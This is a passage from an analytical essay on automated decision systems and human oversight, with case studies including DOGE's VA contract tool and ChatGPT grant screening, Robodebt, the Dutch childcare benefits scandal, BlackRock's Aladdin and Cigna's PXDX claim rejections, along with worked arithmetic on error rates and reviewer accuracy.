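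The AI tool's influence depends on how many of the 2,000 contracts it flagged were among the 655 the VA cancelled, so neither total is the number of contracts that AI cancelled. If the tool covered all 76,000 contracts and only 24 of the flagged ones were cancelled, the VA cancelled 1.2% of flagged contracts and about 0.9% of the others, so a flag made little difference. If 300 flagged contracts were cancelled, the rates were 15% and 0.5%, and a flag made a large difference. The department could settle this by publishing one list showing, for each contract, whether the tool flagged it and whether it was cancelled, but it has not done so. Two senators who asked the VA's inspector general to investigate complained that the list the department had sent them was "riddled with errors and inaccuracies" (ProPublica).

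Supporters of delegation can fairly say that they don't recommend this kind of software. The VA had no record of which past cancellations had done harm, so nobody could test the tool against real outcomes, as researchers had tested the formulas in Meehl's studies. Reading 76,000 contracts in a month is the sort of work that staff have no time for, but a mistake could do far more harm here than in Walmart's small negotiations.

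The case counts more against the way DOGE divided the work between software and people. Economists who want software to predict and people to judge would have used the software to find duplicate contracts, expiry dates and prices, and asked hospital staff what would happen if each service stopped. DOGE instead used Lavingia's tool to assess what the department needed, before anyone who ran a ward had seen the list. The missing records would show whether the staff who reviewed the list made that judgement for themselves.

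DOGE's savings figures are not a reliable guide to whether the cuts were worth making. It reported more than $61 billion in savings from 13,476 terminated contracts across the government, but the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, found wide discrepancies. Defense News (2026) describes a military health contract, outside the VA, for which DOGE claimed $1.76 billion in savings. GAO found that nobody had terminated or reduced the contract, and that it had saved nothing. Even an accurate figure would leave out the costs of cancellation, such as hiring staff to do the work or repairing a lift that nobody inspected.

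### Grants at the National Endowment for the Humanities

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that pays for research, museum projects and documentaries. In April 2025 it cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. Scholarly associations and writers sued, and their lawyers obtained spreadsheets, emails and testimony from the people involved. As a result, the public knows much more about these decisions than about those at the VA.

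The *New York Times* reported in March 2026, citing court filings, that two DOGE employees had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" They told it to answer in fewer than 120 characters, starting with yes or no and followed by a brief explanation, but didn't define DEI. ChatGPT marked a grant for a new heating and cooling system at a North Carolina museum as DEI, on the grounds that better conditions for the collection would help give diverse audiences access to it.

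The wording of the prompt explains much of this. "At all" sets the threshold close to zero, and almost any project that serves the public relates to diversity in some way. The order of the answer also matters because a language model writes from beginning to end. If it has to start with yes or no, the explanation comes too late to improve that verdict, although models that work through a problem before answering are less affected. A reviewer may mistake the explanation for the reasoning behind the decision. A description of a few lines also contains none of the material the agency's expert panels had read when they approved the grant.

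According to the filings, NEH's own staff had already sorted grants by how closely they touched on DEI, and DOGE's list went well beyond theirs. The acting chairman, Michael McDonald, thought some of the projects on DOGE's list were harmless but left the decision to the DOGE employees. The termination letters went out under his name. This was a human check in the sense that someone with authority saw the list and had doubts about it, but he did not act on them.

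Judge Colleen McMahon, of the federal court in Manhattan, temporarily blocked some of the terminations in July 2025. In May 2026 she ruled the mass termination unlawful because it violated the constitutional protections of free speech and equal treatment, and because DOGE had no legal authority to end the grants. ChatGPT had produced the labels, but she held the government responsible for acting on them. Her ruling stands unless a higher court overturns it. It came more than a year after the termination letters, and a documentary team that has broken up in the meantime may not be able to start again.

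The filings suggest that McDonald deferred to people with political backing who wanted large cuts quickly, even though he saw problems with the list. The NEH case is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that people stop judging once software makes recommendations. A human list of keywords might have led to many of the same terminations, and the government had cancelled grants and contracts in other agencies without ChatGPT. The software probably contributed mainly speed and a written reason for every grant, which made the exercise look more like a review than it was.

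The written record also helped the people who lost their grants, as one would expect from Kleinberg and colleagues' argument about inspection. The plaintiffs could show the judge the exact question DOGE had asked about their work. An official who had skimmed 1,400 descriptions and crossed out the ones she disliked would have left much less evidence. But the plaintiffs had to sue to get the prompt, and ProPublica got the VA's list of flagged contracts only through a source.

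### Tools that send a tender to an auditor

Governments and civic groups have also used software to look for suspicious tenders without letting it choose a winner or cancel anything. In Brazil, a program called ALICE scans federal tender notices every day for signs of trouble, such as conditions that restrict competition. It also checks bidders against other government databases and sends alerts to auditors. The federal comptroller's office and the federal audit court both use versions of it. Because ALICE works from the notice, auditors can ask a purchasing body to correct a tender before it signs a contract, while an ordinary audit often begins after the money has been spent.

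The comptroller's office credits these alerts with the suspension or cancellation of tenders worth billions of reais. Like DOGE's savings claims, this figure has a weakness: it measures the spending that auditors interrupted, which can be much larger than the amount saved. If a city suspends a R$10 million tender for school meals, removes an unfair condition and runs it again for R$9.5 million, it saves R$500,000. The net benefit is smaller still if the children went without meals for a month in between. To measure ALICE's effect properly, the office would have to compare final prices with those of similar tenders that auditors did not check, ideally by choosing at random which borderline alerts to pursue.

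Transparency International Ukraine, a campaign group, runs a monitoring platform called Dozorro alongside Prozorro, Ukraine's public procurement system. In 2018 the group added software to predict which tenders were risky. About 20 experts judged some 3,500 tenders as risky or not, and the software learned which features went with the risky ones. It then passed suspicious tenders to civic organisations, which investigated them and recorded whether the suspicion was justified, so that the software could be corrected for flagging too much as well as too little. DOGE's corrections to the VA tool were all instructions to flag more.

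Transparency International Ukraine reported that, compared with its existing risk indicators, the software found 26% more tenders with an unjustified choice of winner, 37% more with unjustified disqualifications and 298% more, or almost four times as many, with signs of collusion. These are the developer's own results from the start of the project, and they don't include the number of false alarms. If the old indicators found 100 collusive tenders and the new software found 398, the software would be very useful if it had flagged 500 tenders in total but nearly useless if it had flagged 40,000, because no civic group could investigate so many.

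A tool with many false alarms can still be worth using when a flag only starts an inquiry. The predictor in the earlier auction example flagged 45 rigged auctions and 95 honest ones. If each check takes an auditor two days at €400 a day, all 140 cost €112,000, or about €2,500 for each rigged auction found. That is cheap if rigging typically adds tens of thousands of euros to the price. A government that cancelled all 140 auctions because of the flag alone would also punish the buyers and suppliers in the 95 honest ones.

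Dozorro and the tools that DOGE used differ in accuracy, but what happens when nobody responds to a flag matters at least as much. A tender that Dozorro flags goes ahead unless a person finds evidence against it, so an overworked auditor who ignores the alert lets some corruption through but does no new harm. At the VA and NEH, the list came from officials who intended to cut, and a useful contract or grant on it survived only if somebody defended it in time. An overworked reviewer there would let the government cancel work it needed, even if the error rate were the same as Dozorro's.

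This arrangement is the closest any of these governments came to having software predict and people judge, and Dozorro's early results give it some support. It depends on auditors having the time and independence to follow up. A government whose ministers benefit from a rigged tender can ignore ALICE's alerts as easily as an auditor's letter. Supporters of delegation would object that flags leave the original decision with the official who may be taking bribes, and that checking a few hundred tenders misses the thousands that look normal. Both points are correct, and Albania may eventually show whether software that scores every bid does better. Until Albania's system has run real tenders, using software to choose which tenders auditors read first is the better-documented approach.

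## Whether shared software multiplies mistakes in risk decisions

The arithmetic only partly supports critics of shared software, who fear that one system's mistake does more harm than the separate mistakes of many people.

Suppose 100 benefit offices each have a 5% chance of adopting a wrong method for checking claims. If they choose separately, five offices are wrong on average, and there is about a 1% chance that more than ten are. If they all use one system with the same 5% chance of being wrong, the average is still five, but there is a 95% chance that every office is right and a 5% chance that all 100 are wrong.

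The shared system does more harm on average only if a mistake in 100 offices is more than 100 times as bad as a mistake in one. That is plausible for stocks of gloves, because five hospitals that run out can borrow from the other 95, but if all 100 run out, none can borrow. It is less obvious for wrong debt notices, because each one hurts its recipient about as much however many others are sent, although courts and legal advisers can handle a few thousand complaints more easily than hundreds of thousands. A government can also test one method more thoroughly than 100 different ones, so the shared system may be less likely to be wrong in the first place.

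Real offices fall somewhere between these extremes, because people who took the same training tend to make the same mistakes. Statisticians call such errors correlated. If every office's error has the same variance, and every pair of errors has the same correlation, then

variance of the average error = variance of one office's error × (correlation + (1 − correlation) / number of offices)

Suppose each office's estimate of next year's claims has a standard error of 10%. If the errors are unrelated, the average of 100 estimates has a standard error of 1%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, it is 4.6%, and adding more offices could never bring it below about 4.5%. If all the offices use one shared estimate, it is 10%. So separate human decisions offer some protection, but much less than they would if their errors were unrelated.

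### False alarms when fraud is rare

Like the predictor of rigged auctions, an accurate fraud detector can produce mostly false alarms, and one that covers a whole country produces many of them. Suppose 1% of 1,000,000 benefit claimants are committing fraud, and a detector catches 90% of the fraudsters but wrongly flags 5% of the honest claimants. It flags 9,000 of the 10,000 fraudsters and 49,500 of the 990,000 honest claimants, so about 85% of the people it flags are honest.

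A second check helps only if it makes different mistakes. If the agency adds an equally accurate detector whose errors are unrelated to the first's, and acts only when both flag a claimant, it is left with 8,100 fraudsters and 2,475 honest people, so about three in four flags are right. But if both detectors rely on the same faulty wage records, the second will flag most of the same honest people, and the agency will become more confident without good reason.

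### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied one wrong rule to hundreds of thousands of people without using machine learning. The public inquiry described a rigid set of business rules that allowed only predefined actions, according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

Welfare recipients told the Department of Human Services what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office knew what employers had paid them over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains how the scheme compared the two. The software divided a person's annual pay evenly among the fortnights of the year. If this average was higher than the income she had reported for a fortnight, the department asked her to explain the difference. If she couldn't, it demanded that she repay the benefit she would not have received on the higher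 income.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then studies for the other half, earning nothing and claiming a benefit. Her annual pay is A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight, so the software attributes A$500 of unreported income to each of the 13 fortnights when she truthfully reported zero. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150, she appears to owe A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in total. The department often averaged pay over the employment dates given by the employer instead of the whole year. That would avoid the error for this student if the dates were right, but not for a waiter whose shifts varied from week to week.

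The rule was unlawful because entitlement depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, which an annual total cannot show. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the scheme in effect reversed the burden of proof. Recipients had to find payslips and bank statements from years earlier, although the department had the power to demand those documents itself.

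Before Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and sought information from employers. They averaged income only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the average matched her real income. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that the new scheme was meant to run online with as little staff involvement as possible. If a recipient did not disprove the tax data, the system could automatically raise a debt and add a 10% penalty. A whistleblower said in January 2017 that officers were not allowed to check the results against evidence that people had already supplied.

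Removing the officers also removed a limit on the damage, because an officer who misunderstood the law could harm only as many people as she had time to review. The department had previously reviewed around 20,000 files for each financial year, whereas the new scheme began with 866,857 possible overpayments from three years. By April 2017 it was sending about 20,000 notices a week, with a reported error rate of 20% (Bushell-Embling, 2017, *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system*). Much of the harm from Robodebt therefore came from the volume that automation allowed, as well as from applying the same rule to every case.

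The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) found that the government had plenty of warning. Pilot results implied that 60% of planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The 2015 proposal to ministers didn't mention averaging, and stated that the department would not change how it assessed income. The commission blamed intense pressure for savings, little interest in whether the scheme was legal, and dishonesty by officials who hid its legal weakness. It also found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*.

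The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. In 2020 it settled a class action and agreed to pay A$112 million in compensation to about 400,000 people, roughly A$280 each. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval, which brought total repayments and compensation to A$2.4 billion, as TRT World reported.

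In November 2023 the government accepted all 56 of the commission's numbered recommendations, at least in principle. They include publishing the rules that automated systems follow so that independent experts can examine them, and empowering a public body to audit the systems. Others respond to the way officials hid the problem by requiring budget proposals to state whether they need a change in the law, and requiring departments to help the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reported in 2026 that these budget and Ombudsman reforms were in place. Accepting a recommendation in principle is a weaker commitment, and wider rules on automated decisions are still developing.

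### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, software chose which families to investigate, but people and courts decided how harshly to treat them. The Dutch tax authority pays childcare benefit in advance and checks later whether the parents were entitled to it. From 2013 it used a model trained on past applications to score each application by how likely it was to contain errors, and officials checked the highest-scoring ones by hand.

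Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that these officials were not told why an application had scored highly. Between 2016 and 2018, one of the indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 to be unlawful and discriminatory. Officials could have objected to a family's score or discounted it if they had known it depended on nationality, but they saw only that the model had selected the file.

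A check could do serious harm because the tax authority read the law as all or nothing, rather than only requiring parents to correct a mistake. If parents could not prove that they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, it could reclaim the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros. The Council of State, the country's highest administrative court, upheld this reading until October 2019. Some of the worst cases also started without the model. In 2014, officials stopped payments to more than 200 families because they suspected the families' childminding agency.

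This weakens the case against the software but doesn't exonerate it. The most damaging error was a legal interpretation shared by officials and judges, which would have ruined families however the tax authority had chosen which files to check. But the model determined who was exposed to that error, and it directed a disproportionate share of the checks at people without Dutch nationality.

Parents bore most of the consequences. Many lost savings or homes, and the state has since recognised around 40,000 of them as victims. The government introduced a minimum payment of €30,000 for each affected parent. In January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry had called the affair an unprecedented injustice, the government resigned and prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. Prime Minister Mark Rutte returned to office after the election. The Data Protection Authority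 later fined the tax authority €2.75 million, but the money stayed within the state.

### When everyone uses the same ranking

In both scandals, the system was wrong. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, show that shared software can make overall results worse even when it is more accurate than the people it replaces and nothing unusual happens. They use the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates, and each can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking.

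In an example with invented numbers, two hospitals each need a factory to make their gloves, and each factory can serve only one of them. Factory A is worth €200,000 to a hospital, B is worth €100,000 and C is worth nothing. A ranking of the factories is either correct or mistakenly moves A to last place. Each hospital's own buyer ranks them correctly 80% of the time, and the buyers' mistakes are unrelated. The software is right 95% of the time, but it gives both hospitals the same ranking. The hospitals choose in random order.

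If both hospitals rely on their buyers, each gets €146,000 on average. If one switches to the software, it gets €156,500 and the other gets €141,500. The other hospital therefore switches too, and each then gets €145,000, which is €1,000 less than if both had kept relying on their buyers. Both hospitals overlook A 5% of the time when they share the software's ranking, compared with 4% when they rely on their own buyers.

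The loss in this example is under 1%, and it disappears once the software is right more than 96% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan also find modest losses in the cases they calculate. In one case with three candidates, the total value of the people hired is about 4% lower when both firms use the algorithm. Under some standard assumptions about ranking errors, sharing the algorithm has no effect. But they warn that a small, steady loss is hard to notice because no crisis draws attention to it.

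Later research has been more reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss when firms choose their own source of advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk in markets like the ones it models. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that critics overlook how often people make the same mistakes. For example, hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with a foreign accent. One system can also combine many independent rankings. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared average of the firms' estimates gave better results than separate estimates, and both did better than a single shared estimate. But producing many estimates costs money, and a hospital that can get a ranking from a vendor has little reason to pay for its own.

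Critics also fear that shared software will shut some people out everywhere, since a candidate whom one firm's algorithm rejects will fail at every other firm too. Hedden and Raghavan answer that the number of jobs is fixed, so the same number of people go without work either way. Their answer also fits hospitals that award a fixed number of contracts. It works less well for risk scores in fraud detection, because there is no fixed number of suspects and an agency can investigate everybody above a threshold. The Dutch tax authority also kept a list of more than 270,000 people with possible links to fraud and shared information from it with other public bodies, so a person suspected by one agency could come under suspicion at another.

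Hedden and Raghavan are most convinced by the objection that shared software can limit learning. If a good supplier's first two deliveries happen to be late, software that always picks the supplier with the best record will drop it at every hospital on the system. Hospitals with separate records may give the supplier another chance and discover that it is reliable. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of repeated choices between two options, groups that did not share information identified the better option more often. A hospital network can get the same benefit by reserving a few small orders for suppliers with short or poor records, but each hospital will prefer that another one takes the risk.

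### Aladdin

The largest test of these ideas may be in finance. Aladdin is software from BlackRock, the world's biggest asset manager, which uses it for its own investments and sells it to other institutions. Institutional Investor's *Can Anyone Bury BlackRock* describes it as covering most of an investment firm's work. It measures the risk in a portfolio, models and records trades, and checks that a fund follows its rules. For example, an insurer can use Aladdin to estimate how much it would lose if interest rates rose by one percentage point.

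Markets Media cites a figure of more than 85 asset managers with $18 trillion on Aladdin, and a later *Financial Times* report, summarised by Finadium, put the assets above $20 trillion. Both figures are several years old. Aladdin does not control this money or tell its clients what to buy or sell.

The dispute is over whether clients nevertheless act alike. BlackRock (2014) acknowledged the concern that shared technology could create "group-think", or lead a whole industry to misunderstand a risk. Jody Kochansky, who led the Aladdin product group, replied in the Financial Times' *BlackRock bets on Aladdin as genie of growth* that every client has its own risk department, which examines the model and adds its own views.

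These additions help only to the extent that they make the clients' errors less alike. If Aladdin misjudges a risk by 10% and the clients' adjustments reduce the correlation between their errors from 1 to 0.5, the standard error of the average across 100 clients falls only to about 7%. Kochansky gave no figure for how much the adjustments differ, and a client that pays for Aladdin partly to save on staff may adjust very little.

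Aladdin could also cause harm when its risk assessments are correct. Suppose it correctly shows 100 funds that a bond has become riskier, and each sells €10 million of it. If investors normally buy €200 million of the bond a day, sales of €1 billion will push the price down sharply. The fall makes the bond look even riskier, and more funds sell. More accurate software would not prevent this, but funds with different goals or time horizons might, because some of them would buy.

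Britain's financial regulator has warned that the failure of a large portfolio and risk system could seriously harm consumers or damage the market, according to Finadium. An outage would stop clients from seeing their risks or trading normally, even if they all held different opinions. The regulator can reduce this danger by requiring backup systems, but a backup that runs the same model will reproduce any mistake in it.

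It is hard to tell whether Aladdin makes its clients act alike, because large investors also read the same news and follow similar regulations. A good test would compare how closely a firm's trades matched those of Aladdin's other clients before and after it adopted the software, and make the same comparison over the same period for similar firms that never adopted it.

### How long a shared mistake lasts

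Defenders of shared software reply that its mistakes are easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan make this point about discrimination in hiring. When employers all use the same software, results depend directly on one ranking instead of on many rankings that interact. If that is right, shared mistakes should also end sooner. For example, if separate offices take five years to notice their mistakes and a shared system's users take one, the shared system makes a fifth as many wrong decisions at the same monthly error rate.

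If separate offices take five years to notice their mistakes and users of a shared system take one, then at the same monthly error rate the shared system makes a fifth as many wrong decisions.

Robodebt gained no such advantage. Departmental lawyers advised in 2014 that raising debts from averaging alone might be unlawful, but the pilot began in early 2015 and the government did not stop the practice until November 2019. Front-line staff reported the mistake, and tribunal members ruled against averaging in numerous cases, but each ruling cancelled one person's debt and left the rule in place.

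The Ombudsman might have stopped the scheme in April 2017, but he found the system "capable of accurately calculating the debt", as Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reported. The Royal Commission later found that two departments had deceived his office. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded in 2026 that one former official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman, and another by misleading colleagues who were preparing the original proposal. It cleared four other people and referred no one for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence. In April 2019, seven months before the averaging stopped, the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) was still reporting "significant progress" on improvements to the scheme.

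The Dutch errors also lasted for years. Nationality remained an indicator in the risk model for more than two years. The Dutch ombudsman criticised the treatment of the families from the childminding agency in August 2017, but the Council of State took more than two further years to abandon the all-or-nothing reading. Aladdin has had no publicly known error of this kind, so it provides no evidence either way.

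The defenders have a stronger case about correcting mistakes once somebody decides to act. Because Robodebt used one rule, the government could identify the debts that depended on it, cancel them and refund hundreds of thousands of people. If 100 offices had each made different mistakes, officials would have had to read the files one by one. How visible the mistake is also matters. The repeated $34 million values at the Department of Veterans Affairs were easy to spot, whereas each Robodebt notice looked plausible on its own.

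An agency can detect a plausible mistake by having officers decide a random sample of cases without seeing the software's answer. If the software finds a debt in 60% of the sample and the officers find one in 20%, the agency will know within weeks that one of them is wrong. The officers need to use different evidence from the software, such as payslips, or they will repeat its mistake. The result must also go to somebody who does not depend on the savings, because Robodebt's managers expanded the scheme despite a similar warning from its pilot.

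## Whether a human reviewer still decides

Many organisations guard against software mistakes by requiring a person to approve each decision. Reviewers make mistakes too, so this improves results only if they correct more mistakes than they introduce.

A human reviewer can introduce more errors than she corrects. Suppose a hospital's software gets 4% of its orders wrong. A buyer reviews every order, corrects a quarter of the mistakes and wrongly changes 2% of the correct orders. Out of 10,000 orders, the software gets 400 wrong. The buyer corrects 100 of those but spoils 192 of the 9,600 correct ones, so the hospital ends up with 492 wrong orders, or 4.92%.

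| Share of mistakes caught | Mistakes missed | Correct orders spoiled | Total wrong per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 300 | 192 | 492 |
| 48% | 208 | 192 | 400 |
| 60% | 160 | 192 | 352 |
| 80% | 80 | 192 | 272 |
| 100% | 0 | 192 | 192 |

The buyer has to catch more than 48% of the mistakes before review reduces the total. In general, review reduces it only if

catch rate / spoiling rate > (1 − software's error rate) / software's error rate

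If the software gets 4% of orders wrong, the buyer must be more than 24 times as likely to change a wrong order as a correct one for her review to reduce errors. If better software cuts the error rate to 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely. A buyer who spoils 2% of correct orders would then introduce more errors than she fixes, even if she catches every mistake.

Counting mistakes treats them all as equally bad. If a missed mistake costs the hospital €1,000 and a spoiled order costs €100, the first buyer saves the hospital €100,000 and costs it €19,200. Her review is then worth about €8 an order, and the hospital should keep it if it costs less than that.

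### Deference and distrust

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Reviewers with this bias catch fewer of the software's mistakes, while reviewers who distrust software more often replace its correct output with something worse.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands that tested for automation bias, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the experiments found no general automation bias.

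The experiments compared trust in software with trust in experts, so a civil servant who accepts bad advice from both would show no automation bias on this test but would still be a poor reviewer. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from software or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which may have made them more careful.

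Some reviewers do notice wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) studied American child-welfare staff while a technical fault was giving some cases the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. They had other information about each family, but a buyer who sees only a supplier, a quantity and a price has no comparable information.

### Recruiters with good and bad software

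The best-known experiment on inattentive reviewers is Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. He hired 181 professional recruiters to assess 44 job applications each and pick out candidates with strong mathematical ability. He could check their choices because the applications came from a survey that had tested people's skills. Each recruiter was randomly assigned no software or one of three tools, and those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. Two of the tools were imperfect predictive algorithms that software engineers had written for an earlier experiment, and the third always gave the right answer. The first 12 applications were practice, and only the other 32 counted.

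In this table, the recruiters' results are the averages for those without software plus the estimated effect of each tool.

| Tool | Accuracy of the tool alone | Recommendations followed | Recruiters' accuracy | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 72% | 20 |
| Weaker | 75% | 53% | 75% | 30 |
| Stronger | 85% | 74% | 74% | 19 |
| Perfect | 100% | 85% | 85% | 19 |

Dell'Acqua concludes that better software can lead to worse decisions because people stop paying attention. Recruiters with the weaker tool spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, which supports him. The difference in accuracy is much less certain. The share of correct decisions differed by one percentage point between the two tools, which could easily be chance. The difference is clearer, but still borderline, on a ten-point scale that also counts how confident the recruiters were.

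Recruiters with high-quality AI did about two points better than those with no AI, although that difference could also be due to chance. Retellings have made the result more dramatic. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) quotes a popular book as saying that the recruiters with high-quality AI did worse.

The recruiters' bigger problem was overruling the stronger tool too often. In 1,000 applications, the tool would be right about 850 times. The recruiters followed it about 739 times and were right about 744 times, so they must have accepted roughly 667 correct recommendations and 72 wrong ones. This means they rejected about half of its wrong recommendations, but also more than a fifth of its correct ones. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right 85% of the time instead of 74%.

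Dell'Acqua's theory leaves this out because it assumes that a reviewer who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Suppose checking an application is worth a recruiter's effort only when the tool's answer has more than a 10% chance of being wrong. She checks the answer of a tool that is right 85% of the time and gets it right, but she accepts the answer of a tool that is right 92% of the time and is wrong 8% of the time. However, recruiters without software were right only 72% of the time. If a check is no more accurate than that, she should usually accept either tool's answer unless she has information the tool lacks.

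More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker tool but worse with the perfect one, because they were more inclined to rely on their own opinions. A hospital that has its most senior buyer approve recommendations from very accurate software may therefore get more wrong changes to those recommendations.

### Combinations of people and AI

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides broader evidence than the single experiment on recruiters. It pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments, most of which used older kinds of AI. To make different tasks comparable, it measured differences in standard deviations. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. The combination did better than either alone when people were better than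 the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, which covers 420 papers, almost none of them in their earlier study. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse by 0.35 than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. If the better of the two would average 80 points on a test with a standard deviation of 10, the combination would average 76.5. More capable models have not so far removed this loss.

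Both findings matter to an organisation deciding whether a person should approve software's decisions. A firm that compares its buyers' performance before and after they get software will typically see an improvement and conclude that the combination works. Unless it also tests the software alone, it will not know whether the software would have done better without the buyers.

The comparison with the better of the two is somewhat harsh, because the researchers identify the better one after seeing the results, while a firm has to choose beforehand. It also uses only the 171 of 1,955 results in the 2026 study that included AI working alone. The experiments cover many ways of working together, from writing with a chatbot to accepting a diagnosis, so the average does not measure approval in particular. AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only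 30 papers at each stage.

Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI did different parts of a task. This gives some support to economists who want software to predict and people to judge. But the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Reviewers in experiments have time to look at each case, but doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had almost none, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PXDX system checked whether the test or treatment in a claim was on the company's list of those accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, the system sent the claim to a doctor to reject. Former Cigna doctors said they signed these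 rejections in batches without opening the patients' files. One said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At ten minutes per claim, Cigna would have needed about 140 doctors working full time. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months, which would take about 40 hours at the average pace.

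PXDX is a simple matching rule, and its main effect was to make rejecting claims cheaper. According to former executives, processing an ordinary rejection could cost a few hundred dollars, so it was cheaper to pay many small claims than to review them. PXDX cut the cost of a rejection to almost nothing, which made small claims worth rejecting. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list in 2014, it expected to reject 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. Walmart's chatbot made small contracts worth negotiating for the same reason, but suppliers could refuse its offers, while Cigna patients had to appeal.

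Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. It added that these reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care. The company did not answer detailed questions about the numbers. Former doctors said the figures in its spreadsheet were all rejections.

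Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025 the judge dismissed the claims that Cigna had wrongly denied benefits to six named plaintiffs, but let them try again and allowed other parts of the case to continue, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). By August 2026 Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the two sides' *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut. On 30 October 2026 the plaintiffs asked the judge to let them represent 3 million people, according to Hoff's *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026). The courts have yet to decide whether Cigna's process was lawful.

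Appeals are supposed to catch mistakes that a quick review misses, but Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX rejection. The results of appeals also reveal little about the rejections nobody challenged. A congressional committee noted that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people on the public insurance programme) appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded (ProPublica). At least 16% of these refusals were therefore wrong by the insurer's own later standard, and the true share could be as high as 96%, depending on how many of the unappealed refusals were also wrong.

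More time doesn't guarantee a better review. One patient appealed after Cigna refused to pay $350 for a vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient had no previous record of a deficiency, although the patient needed the test to find out whether he had one. An outside doctor overturned the decision seven months after the test.

Managers can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with software. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes a tool that predicts how many days of rehabilitation a patient will need. In internal documents, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the tool, set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction, and staff who missed the target risked discipline. Such a target could give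 reviewers good reason to stay silent even when they are right to disagree with the prediction.

### Green's objection

Ben Green (2021), who teaches at the University of Michigan's Ford School, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee governments' algorithms. He argues that people can't do the oversight these policies expect of them and that, as a result, the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. He calls this a "false sense of security" and argues that it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for instance, could answer criticism of its contract tool by pointing to several levels of human review, even though its employees couldn't see who made the final decision.

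Green proposes making institutions responsible for oversight instead of relying mainly on individual reviewers. An agency would first have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. The public would then need a chance to review and approve this case before the agency could adopt the system.

His first point is too strong as a general rule, because the child-welfare staff did respond to wrong scores, but it is well supported where reviewers have seconds per case or see only the software's output. His second point holds even if some reviewers catch errors. An agency that has never measured how often its reviewers catch errors doesn't know whether they protect anyone, so it should not cite their signatures as evidence that the system is safe.

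### How to design a review

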